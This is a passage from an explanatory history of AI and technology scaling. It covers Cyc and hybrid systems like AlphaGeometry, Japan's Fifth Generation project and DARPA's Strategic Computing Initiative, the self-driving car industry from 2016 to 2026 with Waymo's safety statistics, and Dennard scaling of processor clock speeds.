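Cyc is the clearest test of whether the old method of writing rules by hand would have worked with more time and effort. It had about forty years, though Lenat's supporters can say that it never had the money that companies later spent on language models. Computers became vastly faster over those decades, which made neural networks practical because they can learn from more data with more computing power. Faster computers helped Cyc much less, because people still had to write most of the rules.

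### Language models with rule engines and proof checkers

Since 2024 some of the most successful AI systems have combined a language model with a program that follows explicit rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in Nature in January 2024, is close in design to the old expert systems. Its engine applies known rules of geometry to a diagram by forward chaining until it can draw no further conclusions. If it hasn't reached the desired result, a language model adds a point or line and the engine runs again. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model. With rules of thumb written by people in place of the language model, it solved only 18.

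Other systems use a proof checker such as Lean. The language model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows logically from the previous ones. The model can make many mistakes along the way because the checker rejects them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone, sees such combinations as vindicating symbolic AI. In 2023 he and Lenat proposed combining language models with Cyc, so that Cyc's logic could catch the models' errors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued against building human knowledge into AI systems in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that this approach helps at first, but that methods which learn and search with more computing power eventually overtake it.

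Marcus is right that explicit rules are essential to these systems. But the rules of logic and geometry are few, exact and permanent, so nobody has to extract them from a reluctant expert or change half of them every year. AlphaGeometry is a successor to expert systems that reuses their inference engine. Its judgement about what to try next comes from a trained network, whereas expert systems took theirs from interviews.

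A service that Amazon introduced for companies that use chatbots is a better candidate for a return of expert systems. A language model turns a company's policy document, such as its rules on sick leave, into logical rules, and a reasoning program tests the chatbot's answers against them. Writing such rules was the main obstacle in the 1980s, and the language model makes it much less work. Someone still has to check the rules for accuracy before they are used and update them when the policy changes, and they don't help with questions that the policy doesn't cover.

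## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative

Governments also spent heavily on symbolic AI in the 1980s, partly because they feared falling behind other countries. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative show how far public money and national rivalry can sustain a field when its methods work less well than hoped.

### A computer designed for logic

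Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge, translate between languages and understand ordinary speech and writing. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total budget at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

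ICOT committed to logic programming and started from Prolog, a language of facts and rules that the Edinburgh group had helped make practical. In a 1986 paper, *Research and development*, the project's researchers hoped logic programming would become a "unifying principle" for hardware, programming languages and databases.

Suppose a program contains a list of parents and their children, and the rule that a grandparent is a parent of a parent. To find Emi's grandparents, the computer looks up her mother and father, then the parents of each. The last two searches don't depend on each other, so two processors can do them at the same time. ICOT expected programs about law, language or biology to contain huge numbers of independent steps like these, and designed "parallel inference machines" with many processors to carry them out.

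### Why ordinary processors overtook ICOT's machines

The Fifth Generation project built working machines. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system that shared work among them, and programs for legal reasoning and genetic data. On suitable problems, the machines ran dozens to hundreds of times as fast as a single processor. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, by an outside reviewer, gives a speed of 100 million inferences a second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule.

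But ICOT had given up automatic search, part of what made logic programming attractive. When a rule fails, Prolog goes back and tries another. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so ICOT's parallel language, KL1, commits to one rule whose conditions hold and never goes back. Programmers who wanted a search had to write it themselves.

The speed advantage was also temporary, as it had been for Lisp machines. If a fraction s of a program's work has to happen one step at a time, Amdahl's law gives the most that N processors can speed it up:

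$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

If only 1% of a program's work must be done in sequence, the program runs about 83 times faster on 500 processors than on one. A single ordinary chip that doubles in speed every eighteen months, the rate assumed for the Lisp machines' rivals, improves that much in just under ten years, about as long as the project lasted. Better software narrowed the gap further. In 1990 Peter Van Roy of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a good compiler could make some small Prolog programs run about as fast on an ordinary processor as programs in C, a standard fast language.

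ICOT gave its software away in 1992. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a two-year follow-on project then moved KL1 to ordinary Unix computers, and ICOT closed in March 1995. ICOT had not produced machines that could converse or translate freely. By then IBM's statistical method, which used neither logic programming nor special hardware, had restarted progress in machine translation.

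### How fear of Japan paid for an American programme

In the United States, the Fifth Generation was useful to people who wanted money for computing. Edward Feigenbaum warned that without massive public investment in expert systems, Japan would overtake America in computers as it had in televisions and motorcycles, according to Communications of the ACM. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that computer research had been underfunded since the 1970s. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history of the American programme, describes the Japanese project as a threat that researchers like Kahn could also use to win funding, and says that many in Congress found it more alarming than the Soviet Union.

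*Strategic Computing*, DARPA's 1983 plan, estimated that the initiative would cost about $600 million over its first five years. DARPA spent just over $1 billion in ten years, about 2.4 times the budget of the Fifth Generation project it was responding to.

Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid. Networks and chip-making services were at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, parallel computers, and AI abilities such as vision, speech and expert reasoning. Kahn wanted to fund these lower layers and see what they made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products, so the plan put three at the top: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

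In its plan, DARPA assumed that AI researchers had already made most of the necessary advances separately, and that it could combine them and run them on much faster machines. It estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, compared with 30 to 40 million on the computers of 1983. DARPA recognised the risk, and said it was building real applications partly to find out whether laboratory systems would behave differently at full size.

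### The autonomous land vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. It was an eight-wheeled box, ten feet high, with a video camera in front. In May 1985 it followed a road near Denver for just over a kilometre in about eighteen minutes, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle.

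Detecting the road was much harder than anyone on the project had expected. Depending on the light, the program could mistake shadows, patches of new asphalt or dirt from other vehicles' tyres for the road's edge. One detection method assumed flat ground and failed on hills. Another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but was too slow for the computers on board. A faster computer would have made the third method practical, but the program would still have needed a way to distinguish shadows from the road's edge.

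Martin Marietta also had to give public demonstrations every few months, so its engineers used equipment they could buy immediately and avoided experimental software that might fail in front of the press. This made the vehicle a poor test of the new technology.

The vehicle was still improving when DARPA stopped developing it. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, and on 5 November it averaged 14 km/h on the road and steered around plastic dustbins. A review panel visited the next day, and DARPA ended development on the panel's advice. DARPA kept the vehicle for a few months as a test bed for researchers, who hardly used it, and cancelled the programme in April 1988. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

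In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll. The program's vehicle did roll, but it still lost its funding.

### Speech recognition and the other projects

Speech recognition went much better. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that had a vocabulary of 250 words and could recognise continuous speech from any speaker. About a year later it recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy. By the end of the programme, researchers had reached the original target of 10,000 words.

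These systems, like IBM's, relied on probabilities estimated from data, so they improved with more recordings, and faster computers let them compare more possibilities. DARPA also tested systems on the same material each year, so everyone could see which techniques worked and copy them. The National Research Council credits the tests with spreading good methods quickly, but notes that they may have discouraged researchers from trying very different ones.

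Expert systems did worse. DARPA wanted a general-purpose tool that could handle 30,000 rules, but its contractors, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, never produced one. By 1987, Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge was describing the goal as 10,000 rules or more. Five years later, he wrote that the field still lacked a theory of how to organize rules so that a system could grow without becoming unintelligible.

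Programs built for one task were more useful. The Navy's system for tracking the readiness of its Pacific ships did in ninety minutes what had taken staff about fifteen hours. The pilot's assistant yielded some useful parts, but DARPA cancelled it before it was complete.

### How the 1983 assumption compares with scaling

The case for scaling language models also rests on the idea that existing methods will do much more with more computing power, and this time the evidence is better. In 1983 DARPA had some impressive small systems and a forecast of faster chips, but nobody had measured how much expert systems or vision programs improved as computing power increased. Kaplan and colleagues measured this for language models across a wide range of sizes.

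Training a language model with more computing power changes what it can do, whereas faster machines could not supply an expert system's missing rules, as Cyc showed. The part of Strategic Computing most similar to scaling is therefore speech recognition, where researchers also estimated probabilities from data and faster hardware helped roughly as DARPA had hoped.

Vision is more complicated. By the earlier rough estimate, training AlexNet in 2012 took 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. If we count one instruction as one operation, a computer running at DARPA's upper target of 100 billion instructions a second could have done that in about two months, so the target was not absurdly low. Researchers lacked a large collection of labelled photographs and the confidence to train a big neural network on it. Faster computers eventually led to much better machine vision, but through a different method from the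 ones DARPA had planned to speed up.

People who rely on scaling should still worry about one similarity to Strategic Computing. DARPA set targets its contractors could measure, in instructions and rules per second, and assumed that meeting them would lead to a useful assistant for pilots. Scaling curves for language models predict loss, and it is likewise an assumption that lower loss will lead to models that can do most of a person's job. That assumption is more reasonable than DARPA's because people already pay for products built on language models.

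### Where the money went

Rivalry with Japan got Strategic Computing started, but it did not protect the budget. These are the planned and actual sums from Roland and Shiman, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Original plan | Available for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Part of the 1985 shortfall was work that moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In December 1985, a new law required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Reagan exempted missile defence, so other military research lost more. Fear of the Soviet Union protected missile defence, partly at the expense of Strategic Computing, which Congress had funded out of fear of Japan. Neither cut was a judgement on AI, since Strategic Computing had barely begun.

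Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. He thought AI was possible in principle but that its existing algorithms did not scale, and he compared pursuing it to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers would not help. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz spared speech recognition, however, and began funding research on neural networks.

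DARPA increasingly put its money into high-performance computing, to build very fast parallel computers for problems such as weather prediction. Its new goal was a machine that could do a trillion operations a second. Several agencies joined this work in a shared programme, and the White House requested $638 million for it for 1992, $149 million more than the year before. Government support for computing grew while DARPA's support for AI shrank. A country that fears falling behind in technology has a reason to keep spending, but it can switch to another technology when the first one disappoints.

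In 1992 the Japanese government similarly began another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which moved away from logic programming and included neural networks.

### Navlab

Carnegie Mellon's researchers doubted they would get much time for experiments with Martin Marietta's vehicle, so DARPA paid for them to build their own. Their vehicle, Navlab, was a Chevrolet van with room for the computers and the graduate students who ran them. In its first tests it moved at ten centimetres a second.

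Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project outlived the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the Strategic Computing project it was meant to support. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, trained a small neural network to steer Navlab by showing it camera images paired with a human driver's steering, so nobody had to write rules for shadows or road edges. Navlab II, a converted military truck, used neural networks to drive at up to 62 miles an hour. In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in Navlab 5. A later program steered for about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes.

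Funding for military robot vehicles also recovered quickly, after a stall of about three years. After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to "smart" weapons, DARPA started a new programme, and this time the Army paid part of the cost.

### Failures or foundations

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed at its stated aim, machine intelligence, because it never integrated its parts. The vehicle's engineers couldn't use most of the vision research, and the general expert-system tool that other projects were supposed to build on never arrived. They still think DARPA spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. That explanation fits vision and expert systems better than speech.

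The National Research Council is much more positive, and calls the returns on public investment in AI enormous. Its best evidence from these years is speech recognition. Dragon Systems, which went on to sell the dictation program mentioned above, had DARPA contracts from 1986. Supporters also point to DART, a program that planned military transport during the Gulf War. Some people say it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing, but that is hard to check because it depends on what the planning would have cost without DART.

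The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes the land vehicle project as the next major advance in outdoor driving by machines. Navlab's long life supports the view that DARPA was building foundations. But similar work was under way without DARPA's money. In 1987 a van from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway, several times as fast as Martin Marietta's vehicle. Strategic Computing probably sped up American research on self-driving vehicles, but the field didn't depend on it.

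The Fifth Generation also got good reviews at the end. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project's use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software, and its gains from parallel processing. A theorem prover running on ICOT's machines settled several open questions in algebra. But Bibel specialized in automated reasoning and was judging the quality of the research. The project did badly as industrial policy, since the computer industry adopted neither its machines nor its language. According to Roland and Shiman, the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the project's ten years.

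## Self-driving cars from 2016 to 2026

Research on self-driving vehicles continued after the autonomous land vehicle project of the 1980s ended, and DARPA gave it new momentum with three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, getting stuck after 7.4 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won. In November 2007, six finished a 60-mile course through the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and cope with other cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009. In 2016 the project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

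### The promises of 2016 to 2018

Self-driving cars had gone from total failure to driving in traffic in under four years, and many companies expected the remaining work to go as quickly.

| Date | Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
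| October 2016 | Tesla | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise took its first public riders in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million rides a day | About 4,000 cars and 70,000 rides a day in late 2026 |

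Some insiders were more careful. In March 2016, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, made a forecast that has held up well. He said driverless cars might be three years away or thirty, and that the truth was a bit of both because they would arrive in easy places first.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor use driverless cars as an example of how badly industry leaders predict AI. They argue that insiders have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and that technical expertise doesn't help much with business and social questions, such as how far a society will let companies experiment on public roads. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Ford and General Motors lost billions of dollars acting on their own forecasts and so presumably believed them.

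### Rare situations

Driving on an ordinary day was mostly a solved problem by 2016. The difficulty was the large number of strange things that happen on roads, each of them very rare.

Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and that a car encounters each kind once in 100 million miles on average. It will encounter an odd event every 1,000 miles, or about once a month for a typical American driver. After ten million miles, which Waymo's whole fleet reached in October 2018, the engineers will have seen about 10,000 odd events, nearly all of different kinds. Even if they update the software to handle all of these, more than 90% of the kinds remain, and the cars still encounter a new one about every 1,100 miles. The numbers are invented, but they show how a team can work hard for years and barely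 reduce how often its cars encounter something they can't handle. The only way to do much better is to build software that can handle unfamiliar situations.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. She was the first pedestrian killed in a self-driving crash. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she was moving into the car's path. The human supervisor in the car wasn't watching the road.

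A rare situation can also affect a whole fleet at once. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some of them still sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. There were so many requests at once that the replies came late, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

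### How many miles prove that a car is safe

People drive better than their reputation suggests, at least as measured by deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. If a driverless car had exactly that death rate, p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without any deaths would be about

$$e^{-pn}$$

To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people, the company needs so many miles without a death that a car with the human death rate would manage them less than 5% of the time. That gives

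$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this calculation in 2016. They pointed out that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. One death during the test raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Strictly, the mile count should start again after any big change to the software.

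Waymo's cars passed 300 million miles in October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). At least two people have died in crashes involving them, both after someone else hit the Waymo car, so by this strict test the company hasn't yet shown that its cars cause fewer deaths. It would need about another year and a half without a death to do so, at the 50 million miles a quarter given in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

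No company could wait for that kind of proof before carrying passengers, so companies relied on simulation, test drivers and data on less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

### The contraction

Uber was the first to leave. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit, which investors had valued at $7.25 billion the year before, to a start-up called Aurora. Uber received shares in Aurora but also had to invest $400 million in the company. In April 2021 Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million.

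Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with about $3.6 billion, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its engineers to driver-assistance features, saying that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off.

In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, but its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so it pulled over to the kerb, a sensible response to most collisions, and dragged her about twenty feet. Cruise did not at first make clear to regulators that its car had dragged her. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country.

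Apple cancelled its car project in February 2024, after ten years of work. That spring, Fortune (2024) described the industry as an endurance race and listed Uber, Cruise and Apple among the casualties. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016.

### Whether it was a winter

Some observers argued in 2023 that self-driving cars had not entered a winter, because investment continued even though expectations had gone unmet and public interest had faded. The data firm CB Insights counted more than $12 billion of investment in self-driving companies in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade, and the number of patents was still rising.

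The trouble with this argument is that 2021 was the peak. Venture funding for the field fell by roughly half or more in 2022 and stayed low in 2023. The biggest spenders followed a different path, however, as these figures for the two leading American companies show, in billions of dollars:

| Year | General Motors' operating loss on Cruise | Waymo's funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.0 | none |
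| 2020 | 0.9 | about 3 |
| 2021 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | none |
| 2023 | 2.7 | none |
| 2024 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 2025 | not applicable | none |
| 2026 | not applicable | 16, plus a loan of 5 |

General Motors' spending on self-driving cars peaked in 2023, two years after venture investment in the field did. Alphabet covered Waymo's losses in the years when Waymo had no funding round, and in July 2024 it pledged up to $5 billion more, Quartz reported.

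The optimists of 2023 were right about the two leaders but wrong about most other companies. Funding stalled for two or three years for companies that depended on outside investors, and many did not survive. "Shake-out" describes this better than "winter", because total funding recovered quickly and moved to the company whose cars worked best.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo was giving about 10,000 paid rides a week in early 2023, according to figures quoted by Human Progress. It reached 50,000 in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), 100,000 in August 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*) and 250,000 in April 2025 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). It reached 500,000 less than two years after May 2024 (Oh). Waymo served three metropolitan areas in early 2025 and ten by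 March 2026.

Growth has slowed since then. Sacra (2026), a company-research firm, still gives "more than 500,000" rides a week for early November, with about 4,000 cars in 14 cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reaches a much higher estimate by scaling up 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area to the whole fleet. That is probably too high, because California's regulator counted only 1.53 million rides statewide in September, including Los Angeles, where Waymo has more than 900 cars. If cars elsewhere were as busy as the average car in California, the national total would be around 630,000 a week.

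The California figures are the most reliable because companies have to report them. Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* shows that they start at 12,617 paid rides in August 2023, so Waymo's monthly rides there grew about 120-fold in three years. Donnelly estimates in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* that Uber and Lyft provide 25 to 27 million rides in the state each month, so Waymo's total is still only about 6% of theirs.

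The same data show some of what the service costs to run. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Remote staff helped a car about 162,000 times, or four times per hundred rides. Rides dipped in July and August, around the time Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

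Waymo is also still losing a lot of money. The Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is smaller, but Alphabet doesn't publish it.

Forecasts remain optimistic. In February 2026 Waymo said new funding would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities that year, and Hong counts 15 American cities in total by the end of October, up from six. The company was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026), but in November it was providing little more than half that number. It planned to open in London in September, but in the middle of that month it did not yet have a permit (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless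 rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). It now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026), the same as the number of Jaguars it announced in 2018.

### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Deaths are too rare to support a firm comparison with human drivers, so Waymo compares injuries. Its researchers count the crashes its driverless cars have per million miles and estimate the rate for human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities. They base the human rate on police reports, adjust it for where Waymo's cars drive most, and raise it to allow for crashes not reported to the police.

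In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Over 270 million miles, Waymo (2026) reports reductions of 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The results have held up as the fleet has expanded into new cities.

Critics object that the company is evaluating its own safety record, and that the adjustment for unreported crashes makes human drivers look worse. The American road safety agency estimates that police reports miss about a third of injury crashes. Without a correction of that size, the reduction for pedestrians would still be about 90%, rather than 93%.

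A better objection is that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven with nobody in the car, while a human-driven car always has at least one person aboard who could get hurt. This makes Waymo's overall injury figures look better than its driving alone would justify. It doesn't affect the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, so those are the most trustworthy.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, so Waymo's advantage over a sober person in a new car may be smaller. The average is still the right comparison for judging whether a city's streets become safer.

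Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. In a 2024 study, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined claims from 25.3 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars. The cars led to two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's staff were co-authors, but the human benchmark came from Swiss Re's own data. Together with the pedestrian figures, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they operate.

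### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car to supervise. It began offering some rides there without the employee in January 2026, and has since expanded to other cities. According to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), the area Waymo added in one week of October 2026 was about as big as Tesla's whole service area in Houston.

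Chinese companies have come much closer to Waymo. Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, reported 250,000 driverless rides in a week in October 2025, the level Waymo had reached that April. Two smaller operators, Pony.ai and WeRide, went public in New York in late 2024, as General Motors was giving up on robotaxis. The recovery is therefore hard to attribute to anything only Waymo had.

### What ended the stall

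Patient funding was clearly necessary. By October 2023 Cruise had driven more than five million miles without a person at the wheel, and Waymo about seven million. Fourteen months later Cruise had lost its funding, and Waymo had just raised $5.6 billion. Cruise's conduct after the crash was part of the reason, but General Motors also said it didn't want to keep spending the time and money needed to expand. Alphabet kept funding Waymo, and supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion Waymo raised in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Claims Journal.

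Apple had money but went ten years without a product, so money alone wasn't enough. Waymo's money paid for two kinds of progress that are hard to separate.

One was ordinary engineering. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and compare what they detect with detailed premade maps. Waymo introduced its fifth set of sensors in March 2020 and opened a service without anyone at the wheel to the public in Phoenix that October. Most of the rides in the later boom were in Jaguars with these sensors. The cars could therefore handle basic driving without a person several years before the growth in rides, at least in a sunny city with wide roads. Much of the work in between went into harder cities, night driving, rain, remote assistance, and cleaning and charging the cars.

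The other was better machine-learning models. Early driverless cars used neural networks mainly to recognise objects and relied heavily on hand-written rules to decide what to do. Waymo's papers describe a gradual move away from those rules. In 2018 Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky (the creator of AlexNet) and Abhijit Ogale trained a network called ChauffeurNet to drive by imitating people. Thirty million examples weren't enough. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the network had few chances to learn how to get out of it. The group had to add artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course and penalise simulated collisions.

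In 2022 a Waymo group trained a network by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The added training cut failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. The next year another group treated the movements of cars and pedestrians like words in a sentence and trained a transformer to predict the next ones.

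In 2025 Waymo published scaling curves for such models, using about 500,000 hours of driving. Error in predicting road users' movements fell smoothly as training compute rose, much as Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. Larger models also drove better in simulation. This suggests that scaling may solve the rare-situation problem, since a model that has learned general patterns of behaviour doesn't need a separate fix for every odd event. But the curve measures average error, and dangerous events affect that average least because they are rare.

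The timing is evidence against the idea that the newest models ended the stall. Waymo's rides were already growing quickly when, in October 2024, it described EMMA, a single model built on Google's Gemini that goes directly from camera images to a driving plan. Its developers said it could handle only a few images at a time, couldn't use lidar or radar, and needed too much computing to run in a car without further work. Tesla went furthest in replacing hand-written code with one large network, which it released to customers in early 2024, but it still started its taxi service years after Waymo.

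Waymo most likely kept its original design and replaced one part after another with learned models, until the cars were reliable enough to deploy in larger numbers. No single new method displaced the old one. The result can still look sudden from outside. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that trips totaled less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly five million a month by September 2025.

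### How long it lasted

The stall in self-driving cars lasted at least five years, measured against what companies had promised. General Motors had planned to launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019, but Waymo didn't let everyone in San Francisco order one without a waiting list until June 2024. Waymo still hasn't met its 2018 plan for 20,000 cars.

Measured by investment, the downturn was much shorter, lasting between two and three years. Venture funding dropped in 2022, and in October 2024 Waymo raised its largest round up to then.

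Measured by rides, the slow period lasted about four years, though this estimate is less certain. Waymo was providing between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week in early 2020, most with a supervisor at the wheel, and about 10,000 a week in early 2023. Growth became rapid only in 2024. Rides had not grown rapidly before, so this was a slow start rather than an interruption. The cars improved throughout, but people who judged them by the promises of 2016 had little reason to notice.

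## Processor clock speeds after 2004

Waymo got through its slow years because Alphabet kept funding it. Processor makers also had plenty of money when clock speeds hit a limit in the early 2000s. Like today's AI developers, they relied on a numerical scaling rule, which had guided them for about thirty years before it failed.

A processor is built from tiny electrical switches called transistors, and a clock keeps them in step. At 3 gigahertz (GHz), or 3,000 megahertz (MHz), the clock ticks three billion times a second. It can't tick faster than the transistors can respond, and they produce heat each time they switch.

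### Dennard's scaling rule

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes how to shrink a transistor and keep it working properly. Dividing every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, k, keeps the electric field inside the transistor unchanged. The IBM team tested this with k = 5, and the small transistors behaved much like scaled-down copies of the large ones.

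A transistor scaled this way switches k times faster, so the clock frequency f can rise by k. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance C (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by a given amount), the square of the voltage V, and the frequency. Capacitance also falls by k, which gives

$$\frac{C}{k}\times\left(\frac{V}{k}\right)^2\times kf = \frac{CV^2f}{k^2}$$

Each transistor uses k² times less power and takes up k² times less area, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

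In a typical generation of chips, k was about 1.4. The table shows what each quantity is multiplied by in one generation, first under Dennard's rule and then if the voltage stays put:

| Quantity | Dennard's rule | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 0.51 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96 | 1.96 |
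| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.96 |

Under Dennard's rule, the successor to a 50-watt chip has about twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and still uses 50 watts. If the voltage doesn't fall, the successor uses 98 watts, and after three generations the chip uses almost 400.

Dennard's rule, which is easy to confuse with Moore's law, concerns how fast all the transistors on a chip can run without overheating it. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it continued to hold long after Dennard's rule had failed.

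### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier blocks most electrons, but heat always gives a few enough energy to cross. This leakage current wastes power even when the transistor is off.

According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), leakage current grows about tenfold each time a transistor's threshold voltage falls by 100 millivolts. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts. Two generations of Dennard scaling would halve that to 400 and multiply leakage by about 10,000. Designers could ignore this at first because leakage started near zero, but by Intel's 2004 generation of chips it was adding noticeably to total power.

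Lowering only the supply voltage didn't work either, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, lowering the supply from 1.2 volts to 0.8 halves the gap from 0.8 volts to 0.4, and roughly halves the switching current. Refrigerating the chip reduces leakage, but for most computers it costs far more than it saves. More exotic materials were expected to give at most a twofold improvement, since any transistor that controls current with an energy barrier has the same problem.

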